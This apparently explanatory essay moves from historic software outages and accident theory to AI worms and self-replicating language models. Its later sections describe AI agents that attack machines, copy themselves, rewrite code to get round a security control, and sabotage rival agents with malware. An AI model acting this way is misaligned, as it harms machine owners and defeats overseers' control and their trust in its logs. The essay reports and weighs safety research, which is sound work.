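When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic made them fail again at once. Microsoft's automatic recovery could not handle a failure this broad, and its usual rollback methods could not quickly undo a change made months before. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. According to the final report, as cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, customers were affected from 16:20 UTC on Thursday until 16:10 on Friday, although some had partial access.

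### Were the defences in use?

The usual protection against a bad update is *staged release*. The operator installs the update on a few machines, watches them for a while, and moves on to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. *Rollback* means returning to the previous version if something does go wrong. All six companies already knew about both methods, and each had at least one safeguard that should have helped.

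| Outage | A safeguard already in place | Why it didn't prevent the outage |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Rigorous testing | The bug needed messages that arrived close together |
| Facebook, 2021 | A tool to block dangerous commands | The tool had a bug |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staged release of program code | Rule files went to everyone at once |
| AWS, 2025 | A check that each address list was new | The check came before a long delay |
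| Cloudflare, 2025 | A limit on the file's size | Exceeding the limit crashed the software |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Load tests and rollback | The tests used weaker machines, and the bug was months old |

CrowdStrike's omission is the hardest to excuse because it already released new versions of Falcon in stages, testing them on its own computers and then on early adopters' before releasing them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't stage the release of rule files because they contained data instead of code, but a data file could also crash a computer. After the outage, it began releasing these files in stages too and gave customers more control over when to install them.

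Staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, since both files caused crashes soon after they arrived. It helps much less against a fault that lies dormant. AT&T's software had run for about a month before it failed, and Microsoft's for more than three months, so even a cautious release would probably have reached every machine by then. Running two different versions permanently might have saved part of each network, but the operator would have had to maintain and patch both.

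Another defence is to divide a system into parts that can fail separately. AWS runs its services in separate regions, and the October outage was mostly confined to Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies. But the regions were not fully separate. Some customers elsewhere could not sign in, and a defect in one database service made customers in every region depend on Virginia for certain credential checks. Of the 18 major outages since 2011 that AWS lists, at least 11 occurred in its eastern US region.

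One new machine can do a lot of harm if it shares a network with others. On 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports that a single new router had overwhelmed the agency's network and that airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, places the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and says the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt as a precaution. Like a market's circuit breaker, it kept people safe by stopping everything, but the disruption was severe. The FAA then suspended further router installations.

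Hochstein counted nine outages in the news that week, including the FAA's and Microsoft's, and found no reports that an attack had caused any of them. At Workday, which runs payroll systems, a disaster-recovery site wrote to the live databases and left their data inconsistent. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, likewise attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

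In one of the nine, a security patch slowed down the National Security Agency's classified network. Staff had installed it to fix flaws discovered the month before. According to Hochstein, the agency and Wall Street executives told Congress that the recent outages were connected with fixing such flaws, but he found explicit reports of this connection only for the agency's outage.

CrowdStrike also had a security reason to release its rule files quickly, because they were meant to counter new methods of attack. But a staged release doesn't have to take long. The file of 19 July crashed computers so soon after arriving that releasing it to a few hundred of them an hour before the rest would probably have revealed the problem.

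## Does the record count as control kept or control lost?

Anyone who thinks people have kept control of computing can point out that all these failures ended, and that most worms died out or became a minor nuisance. AT&T, Facebook and Microsoft each had their systems running again within about a day, and CrowdStrike's customers had nearly finished their repairs after 11 days. The damage was also limited. If NotPetya cost $10 billion, that was about 0.01 percent of world output in 2017. Defences improved after failures, too. Firewalls and automatic updates all but ended worms like Slammer, and CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages.

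Even Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his pessimism about complex technology, accepted much of this. Perrow (2008), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, cites a Canadian team that searched reports on an online forum and found 347 failures that affected essential services between 1994 and 2005, an average of 29 a year. About three-quarters involved software. The failures disrupted airports, banks and hospitals but caused no explosions or toxic releases, and most of the few deaths seem to have come from air crashes. In the published version of the paper, Perrow (2011) suggests that one reason the harm was limited is that computers share a few common standards but differ so much in their networks and protections that one fault rarely reaches them all.

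The case for control lost starts with people who didn't contain the programs they released. Morris couldn't recall his worm, and Stuxnet's makers didn't stop theirs from spreading around the world. Some of the rescues were lucky. Hutchins didn't know that registering WannaCry's web address would stop it, and a power cut in Ghana saved one of Maersk's backup servers. Conficker was still active on a great many computers seven years after it appeared. Companies also repeat one another's mistakes. Microsoft's servers failed in 2026 much as AT&T's switches had in 1990. Better defences are only a partial answer, since attackers who could no longer get through firewalls turned to package registries.

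Both sides can accept all these facts but disagree about whether such failures are inherent in the technology or result from mistakes that better design would prevent. People who study industrial accidents have argued about the same question since the 1980s.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, a short summary of the theory, he identifies two properties that make a system prone to such accidents:

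- *Complex interaction* means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see.
- *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another with little slack, so nobody can pause the process or substitute something for a part that fails.

A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

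Every part of a system can fail, so designers add alarms and backups. But in a complex system, small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw and get past these safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and responding as they had been trained to made matters worse.

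Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, not because they are common. Catastrophes are rarer still, because they also need bad luck. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, time of day or distance from a town was more favourable.

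Some computing failures fit this theory well. AWS's outage in 2025 began when an unusual delay, a routine update and a routine clean-up happened in an unlucky order. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, argue that the 2010 flash crash was a normal accident too. Trading programs watch one another's orders and react within millionths of a second, which is very tight coupling. Safeguards also added to the trouble. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public price reports for several shares fell more than 20 seconds behind on average, while its private feeds were hardly late at all. Many firms' programs noticed the mismatch and stopped trading. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers when the market needed them. (The regulators did not think these pauses played a dominant role.)

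For computing, the theory predicts that complex and tightly coupled systems will keep failing in surprising ways however hard people try to prevent it, and that new safeguards will cause some of the failures. Perrow's more specific forecasts have been less accurate. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he wrote in 1999 that the Y2K problem, in which old software would misread the year 2000, "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". It caused only minor trouble, though organisations had spent years fixing their software first. In 2008 he thought a software failure might kill 1,000 people or more within five or ten years, and in 2011 he gave the same interval. No known software failure has killed that many people at once.

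### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In her view, a safe system needs limits on its behaviour, such as never having the power on while the access door is open. An accident happens when nothing enforces one of these limits.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson describes a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water, so it sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents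 into the air. Every part had worked as specified, but nobody had required the cooling to keep up with the reaction. Leveson says that most accidents involving software are like this, and that the software usually does exactly what its engineers intended.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that accident rates don't match Perrow's classification of industries. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crashed. Mining, which he rated as less complex, has always been dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair, because Perrow's theory covers only accidents that arise from unexpected combinations of failures, and he attributed most mining accidents to simpler, preventable ones. But he admitted that he might have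 judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

Their better objection is that Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Backups do make a system more complicated, but designers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts. Air traffic control keeps planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. When New York's control centre lost its telephone links in 1991, airlines cancelled more than 400 flights, but no planes crashed.

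Designers don't need to foresee every cause of an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting everything that might sink it. Similarly, Shoch and Hupp used the Xerox worm's stop packet to halt it without understanding what had gone wrong.

Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, so the two sides are closer than they sound. Leveson isn't very optimistic about software either. Physical materials limit how complicated a machine can be, but software has no such limit, so people can easily write programs whose behaviour they can't fully predict. She calls this the "curse of flexibility". She compares software to the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, which often exploded because engineers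 didn't yet understand what happened inside the boilers. She also expects safeguards to weaken as organisations try to save money and work faster.

Leveson's theory predicts that a type of failure will become rare once somebody enforces the missing limit, and that new types will appear wherever people build systems they don't yet fully understand. The decline of the old worms supports the first prediction, as does CrowdStrike's crash, which a simple check on the length of a list would have prevented. But investigators can nearly always name a missing limit after an accident, and that doesn't prove anyone could have known to add it beforehand. In August 2015 the trading halts that regulators had introduced after the flash crash interfered with one another, much as Perrow would have expected. Leveson's approach is more useful for preventing a particular failure from recurring, but Perrow's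 gives good reason to expect kinds of failure that nobody has listed.

### The cases nobody counts

Perrow noticed that investigators blame an explosion on conditions they find at the plant, but nobody inspects the plants that had the same conditions and didn't explode. Judging computing by its famous failures has the same flaw. Suppose a company sends out ten updates a day for ten years, and one of the 36,500 crashes its customers' computers. Someone who has heard only about the crash can't tell whether the failure rate was one in 36,500 or one in ten. Dulac and colleagues say that a fair comparison of safety needs accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and nobody has such rates for computing as a whole.

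Quiet recoveries also go uncounted. Min and Borch learned of one at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that gave them unusual access. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both Atlantic cables the firm relied on, although the network provider had deliberately laid them far apart. Tyler's program kept trading from a computer near Chicago, but the firm's staff could no longer monitor it closely. Almost half an hour later they decided to shut it down. Nothing bad happened, so the incident never became famous. It is a good example of control, though a delay that long can be dangerous, since Knight Capital's program ruined Knight in only 45 minutes.

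Researchers cited by Min and Borch estimated that American markets had about 14 small flash crashes every trading day. That is around 3,500 a year, which could be seen as recoveries or as narrow escapes. Leveson and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of near misses with nuclear weapons, since a reader can take his cases as evidence of good luck or of good defences.

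Some of the uncounted cases weaken the optimists' argument. Perrow repeats one estimate that 80 percent of software failures are never reported. If that were true of the failures the Canadian team collected, the real total would be about 1,735 instead of 347. A successful secret intrusion may never enter the record, and the Fast16 sabotage program stayed obscure for about two decades. So anyone judging by famous cases will probably overestimate how often computers fail but underestimate how often owners lose control without knowing it.

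### What 30 recoveries can prove

Suppose people have dealt with 30 serious cases and recovered from all of them without permanent loss. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to turn a run like this into a probability:

1. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a case ends in permanent loss. Before seeing any cases, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*.
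2. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* such cases, each value of *p* therefore gets a weight of (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, where the factor *n* + 1 makes the weights add up to 1.
3. The average of *p* with these weights is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the chance that the next case ends in permanent loss.
4. The average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ with the same weights is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). This is the chance that the next *m* cases all end without one.

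After 30 clean cases, the chance of a permanent loss in the next case is 1/32, or about 3 percent. The chance of getting through another 30 without one is 31/61, so the chance of at least one loss is about 49 percent. A longer record doesn't change this pattern. After 3,000 clean cases, the chance of at least one loss in the next 3,000 is still just under half.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

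| Assumption | Chance of loss in the next case | Chance of at least one loss in the next 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 clean cases, uniform prior | 3.1% | 49% |
| The same, but one of the 30 was a permanent loss | 6.3% | 75% |
| 30 clean cases, starting from an expected loss rate of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 3,500 clean cases, uniform prior | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The uniform prior is hard to defend here because it implies that the first worm had a 50 percent chance of causing permanent loss, which hardly anyone would have believed. Someone who expected one loss in 1,000 cases can use the same formulas by adding 998 imaginary clean cases to the record. The 30 real cases then lower the chance for the next case only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,030.

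The last row includes every small flash crash in a year as a case. This makes the record look much more reassuring, but small crashes may reveal little about large ones.

The calculation also assumes that every case has the same chance of loss and that the cases are independent. Better defences should lower the chance over time, while more capable attackers should raise it. Registry worms that share source code are not independent, and neither are computers that run the same faulty update. No written record could include a loss that left nobody to write it down. The 49 percent therefore shows only that 30 recoveries, by themselves, are weak evidence that the next 30 cases will end well, and it is not a forecast.

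Engineers have the same difficulty with critical software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* quotes a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. If each hour counts as a case, Laplace's rule would require about a billion failure-free hours to support that figure, or some 114,000 years on one aircraft.

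### Whose control, and does recovery count?

The second row of the table raises the question of whether NotPetya was a permanent loss, which statistics can't answer. It was permanent for Ukrainians whose computers were beyond repair, but for the world's shipping industry it was an expensive interruption. Chin and colleagues' definition allows both answers, since it depends on whose control is meant and at what level.

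Much writing about control also takes the designer's point of view. aelkus notes that the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice does this, and contrasts it with a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop she can't afford to upgrade. Intruders gradually take over the laptop until its camera and microphone record her without her knowledge. Only Jessica has lost control. The intruders have all the control they want, and the people who built the laptop and its software may never learn that anything went wrong.

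| Whose control | If only prevention counts | If recovery counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of runaway worms, such as Morris | Lost once the worm spread too far | Still lost, because other people stopped it |
| Owners of infected computers | Lost when the worm got in | Usually regained, unless the worm destroyed files or the owner never noticed it |
| Companies whose own software failed | Lost for minutes, hours or days | Usually regained, though Knight never got its money back |
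| The public, which relies on telephones, hospitals and markets | Lost in some places for a while | Mostly regained |

Manheim and Homewood count only prevention as control. By that standard, nearly every famous case is a loss, except the few where a stop prepared in advance worked, such as the five-second pause in Chicago. The standard seems too harsh for a telephone network, which works as well after an outage as it did before. It suits stolen medical records much better, because a clinic can remove the thief's program but can't make the records private again.

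## What changes when a worm can choose its own attacks?

People wrote the attacks for all of these worms in advance. The Morris worm had four ways into a computer, and WannaCry had one. Once a computer's owner had closed these, the worm could not find another way in unless somebody sent it new code.

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code, could remove that limit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast "encoded logic", which the worm's author sets before release, with "generated logic", which a model produces for each machine after examining it. If one attack fails, the model can try another.

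Suppose there are 20 known weaknesses, and each independently affects 5 percent of computers. A worm that can exploit only one weakness can enter 5 percent of the computers, and patching that weakness stops it. A worm that can exploit all 20 can enter about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If every owner patches one of the weaknesses, that share falls only to 62 percent. In reality, weaknesses cluster on neglected computers, so the share would be lower, but patching one weakness would still make little difference. Some weaknesses also have no patch because the owner created them, for example by never changing a default password.

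A worm's author could in theory write all 20 exploits beforehand. But each would have to work on computers the author had never seen, and default passwords and careless settings differ from one network to the next.

### Fifteen runs in a sealed network

Guan and colleagues built such a worm and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. They planted at least one known weakness on each, including the flaw that WannaCry had exploited. The worm used a free language model from 2025, small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. It started on one machine with no information about the others and repeated this cycle:

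1. It found the other machines and surveyed the software on them.
2. It picked a target, and the model suggested a weakness and a plan of attack. A separate request to the model compared the plan with earlier failures.
3. If the attack worked, the worm tried to gain an administrator's rights.
4. It installed a copy of itself, which began the same cycle.

In 15 runs of a week each, the worm correctly identified the weakness on an average of 31.3 machines, gained full rights on 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper also says that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that is its share of the 31.3 machines. Of all 33, it exploited 70 percent.)

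Only 44 percent of individual attacks succeeded. The failed attacks usually took the right approach but had faulty code. Other copies of the worm could try again wherever one had failed. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, five attempts on each machine would be enough to enter 94 percent of them. But the worm failed to take over about ten of the 33 machines in a week, so some were probably much harder for it than others.

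Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. With access to the published advisories, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines. Owners had about two months to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry struck, but a worm that can read advisories might leave them only a few days.

The worm improvised less than the phrase "generated logic" suggests. The researchers gave it a library of guidance on attack techniques. They also wrote tools for the routine parts of installing copies, because the model kept making mistakes there, and left the model to handle exceptions. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

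The main runs also did not test whether the worm could run entirely on stolen hardware. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so every copy used a shared pool of them. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured GPU machine and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

That dependence on GPUs could help defenders. Copies on ordinary machines have to send their questions to a machine with a GPU, and only five of the 33 were set up as GPU machines. If defenders disconnected every GPU machine that the worm could reach, the remaining copies could not plan an attack. Disconnecting just one would not be enough because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the work moves to another machine when one disappears.

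A few times, the worm rewrote its own code to get around a security control, though nobody had told it to. This meant the researchers couldn't trust its logs, so they inspected the machines directly, much as people at Natanz had to inspect the centrifuges. They also placed all containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it.

### Which models can copy themselves?

Earlier tests had examined whether AI models could copy themselves without breaking into other computers. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models in 2025 on tasks such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. They found that the models posed no credible threat at the time but were improving rapidly. In March that year, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could copy themselves.

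In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tested hacking and copying together. In its paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a model had to break into a server, steal login details, and install a working model there, along with the software and instructions that had directed the attack. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers had planted the servers' security flaws.

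| Model directing the attack | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 6–19% |

Claude and GPT, which had the top two results, installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, on their own computers, whereas anyone can download Qwen. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Claude can start a chain of copies, and the copies that continue it have only Qwen's abilities.

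Still, the success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent within 12 months, according to an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

In another trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from computer to computer across Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt, according to the news report *AI can hack computers and clone itself*. The researchers halted it after three stages, while the last copy was still running.

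A success rate of one in three is enough to sustain such a chain if there are plenty of targets. Each copy has to produce at least one new copy on average, which takes just over three attempts on suitable machines at a 33 percent success rate and about 17 at 6 percent.

### A worm for television boxes

High-end GPUs are expensive, and their owners tend to look after them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by Anthropic published in October, examined whether a worm could use cheap household devices instead. They reported three main results:

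- A small model managed to get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.
- A larger model, with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), ran across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold it.
- In a simulated network of eight Android devices, a worm directed by GLM-5.2, a large free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials.

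Nobody has yet put these pieces of a household worm together. The model on the television boxes wasn't spreading, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Smaller models could do many of the steps but failed to complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call this estimate rough.

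They also had small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. These copies could benefit from earlier ones' experience, unlike copies of a conventional worm.

The television boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If an attack takes 300 requests and each answer is 500 tokens long, the boxes would need about four and a half days for one target, not counting the time to process the requests.

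### Malware that nobody asked for

In all these trials, researchers instructed the models to spread or copy themselves. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, the self-copying code was instead a by-product of ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how researchers asked three agents, all running the same Claude model, to rewrite the same program on a shared machine. They told each agent to use a different programming language and didn't mention the others. The agents could not all succeed, and each kept finding that something had undone its work.

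With every model tested, the agents treated one another as saboteurs and retaliated. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic says they used increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. The examples it quotes mostly involve disguise and shutting down rivals, and the agents were fighting over one shared machine, so this experiment is much weaker evidence about spreading than the others.

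It is better evidence about control, because the result was far from what anyone had asked for. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to step in.

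But more capable agents still fought. Those running the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster. The flash crash also came from programs pursuing incompatible aims, though none of them could lock the others out of the market.

### How much did the researchers make easier?

Critics objected most strongly to Anthropic's October study. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers had used their own software to launch the models and had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target devices required no login. Nolan quotes his conclusion that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at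 The Register raised similar objections.

Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged some of this in the study. Because the login was missing, they called the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

The other experiments made things easier too:

| Experiment | Did researchers direct the models to spread or copy? | What made success easier |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Yes | A known weakness on every machine, no active defences |
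| Palisade Research | Yes | Planted flaws |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes | No login, directing model on a separate server |
| Anthropic, August | No | The agents already had access to the shared machine |

Guan and colleagues accept that their network was artificial. It had no antivirus or other active defence, and every machine could reach every other, which they call a worst case. A real company would have well-protected machines among the weak ones, and the experiment does not show how well the worm would find targets among them. They reply that they took the planted weaknesses from lists of flaws that attackers use, and that the tests were meant to measure how well the worm could plan and adapt. The results establish that, but they don't support a forecast that the worm would capture 62 percent of an ordinary office network.

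The worm was also easy to detect. It sent regular messages over unusual channels, reused stolen passwords across the network and did not try to hide its activity. Guan and colleagues say they deliberately left out concealment to make their prototype less useful to criminals, and that a real attacker could have the model devise ways to hide. That is plausible, since the worm already had the administrator's rights it would need to alter a machine's records. But nobody has published a test of such a worm against defenders who were looking for it, and each added step would give an error-prone model another chance to make a mistake.

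The objection about prompting matters less for worms. The people who released WannaCry wanted it to spread, and someone releasing an AI worm would instruct it to do so. It is a good objection to the separate claim that models will start spreading by themselves, which none of these experiments tested.

### Slow worms and fast ones

Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines. At first it infected machines at a roughly steady rate, whereas the number infected by Code Red doubled repeatedly. Zhou and Freeman expect a household worm to double within days, while Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. If the household worm doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, it would take 60 days to grow from one device to a million.

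Two months gives people plenty of time to respond, but only if they notice the worm and can reach the machines. A television box has no administrator, and its owner has little reason to inspect it as long as it plays films. Conficker survived for years under similar conditions. Guan and colleagues also expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the time defenders have.

AI could also help people write a conventional worm that spreads as fast as earlier ones did. Halstead and Righetti studied this danger, focusing on what they call "elite exploits". These exploits, such as EternalBlue, work without any action by the user, give extensive rights over the machine, and affect widely used software.

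With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, between July 2025 and January 2026. The respondents compared two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

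In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage that year was roughly three times as high. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti's own model gave a smaller increase, about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counted only the first major worm.

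Only 17 to 21 people responded in each wave of the survey, and they had read a draft of the report before making their estimates. Their rough agreement with the report is therefore weaker support than independent agreement would be. Halstead and Righetti themselves recommend treating the figures as orders of magnitude.

The respondents probably expected AI to improve too slowly. The median expert expected it to reach the level in the second scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, and models became much better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think the scenario has come about, because when they wrote, nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a release would be enough to bring it about. The events of 2026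 therefore can't test the damage estimates, which assumed that hackers already had such a model.

The median respondent in each group thought that keeping models behind a company's safeguards and giving defenders a four-month head start would each reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough. The NHS's experience with WannaCry supports their doubt, since many of its organisations had not installed a patch after two months.

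### Has anyone seen one outside a laboratory?

No worm that uses a language model to choose its attacks is publicly known to have spread outside a laboratory. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

The two main abilities such a worm needs, copying itself and directing its own attacks, have appeared separately. The package-registry worms copy themselves, but they follow scripts that people wrote in advance. Guan and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, where an AI agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work of breaking into its targets. People still made four to six important decisions in each operation, and the agent did not install copies of itself on its victims' machines.

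A careful attacker's worm could be in circulation unrecognised, as the first version of Stuxnet was for about five years. But Stuxnet needed hardly any processing power. A worm that runs its own language model takes up most of a GPU or makes a cheap device extremely slow, so its victims would be more likely to notice it.

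## Does this record tell us what to expect of advanced AI?

Nobody has reported an AI worm outside a laboratory, so people who want to know whether advanced AI will stay under control mostly have to argue from older machines. They generally use "advanced AI" to mean systems that can plan and carry out long tasks with little help. Several writers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same history.

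### Can slow people control a fast machine?

Wiener worried most about speed. He advised that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people should make very sure it has the right goal before they start it. Slammer and Knight Capital's runaway program both acted that fast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in control of systems that act faster than they do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They say few real tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

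They think discussions of AI control dwell too much on two extremes. One is to train a model to behave well and then trust it. The other is to have a person approve everything it does, which they expect to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer methods that engineers already use for other software, including circuit breakers, least privilege, monitoring and making important actions reversible. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task needs, so a program that summarises email can't also delete it. Monitoring brings in a person only when a system departs from its expected behaviour.

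The flash crash supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They mention the trading curbs that followed it, but the five-second pause in Chicago is better evidence because it worked during the crash.

But a limit set in advance protects only against failures that somebody roughly foresaw. The exchange had designed its pause for chains of automatic sales, and what happened was close enough to that for the pause to work. AT&T's and Microsoft's tests missed the conditions that later brought their networks down.

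Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have plenty of time, because organisations take decades to adopt a new technology and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That may be true of a hospital deciding whether to buy a product, but not of changes to a product it already uses. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached its customers at once because they had adopted Falcon long before. A company could replace the model behind a popular AI service just as quickly.

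Their argument depends most on the assumption that AI won't become much more capable than people assisted by AI. They accept that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. That person can still switch the program off, but can't tell a brilliant move from a bad one. If much more work becomes like chess, monitoring AI will be much harder than they suggest. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

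### Who sets the goals?

Milton Mueller's post for the Internet Governance Project replies to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at every task. Mueller answers that people decide which tasks AI performs. He argues that a machine has no values of its own, so somebody has to tell it what to aim for. He says it would have to be alive to act against its program, which for him means physical autonomy, self-programming, a survival instinct and the ability to reproduce. He thinks physical autonomy is the hardest of these to achieve and that nobody has come any closer to it since 1950.

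He also separates three levels of control. At the first, a person or machine keeps to its own purpose. At the second, markets and other institutions coordinate many people's choices without anyone directing the result. At the third, people can use public policy to change results they dislike. This describes the flash crash well, but policy is slow, and regulators took two years to approve their lasting rule for single shares.

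Mueller's argument is weakest on physical autonomy, which worms have never needed. Conficker couldn't build a computer, but it survived for years on computers that people bought, powered and repaired, even though every one of them had an off switch. Experimental AI worms aren't alive, but they have copied themselves and occasionally rewritten their own code, which are two more items on his list.

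In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) doubt that people can specify what they want well enough for Mueller's answer to work. Training rewards usually capture only part of what developers intend, and no training covers every situation, so a system could pursue a goal that nobody chose. The researchers call control of software "an old and unsolved problem" because worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. They warn that AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid human intervention. Unlike a worm, such a system might also win people's trust, acquire money and influence important decisions.

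Worms support only part of this argument. They show that people often can't recall software once it is running on strangers' machines, but not that software acquires goals its author never gave it. Code Red attacked the White House website because somebody had programmed it to. Firewalls and automatic updates also greatly reduced internet-wide outbreaks, though nobody has solved the problem completely.

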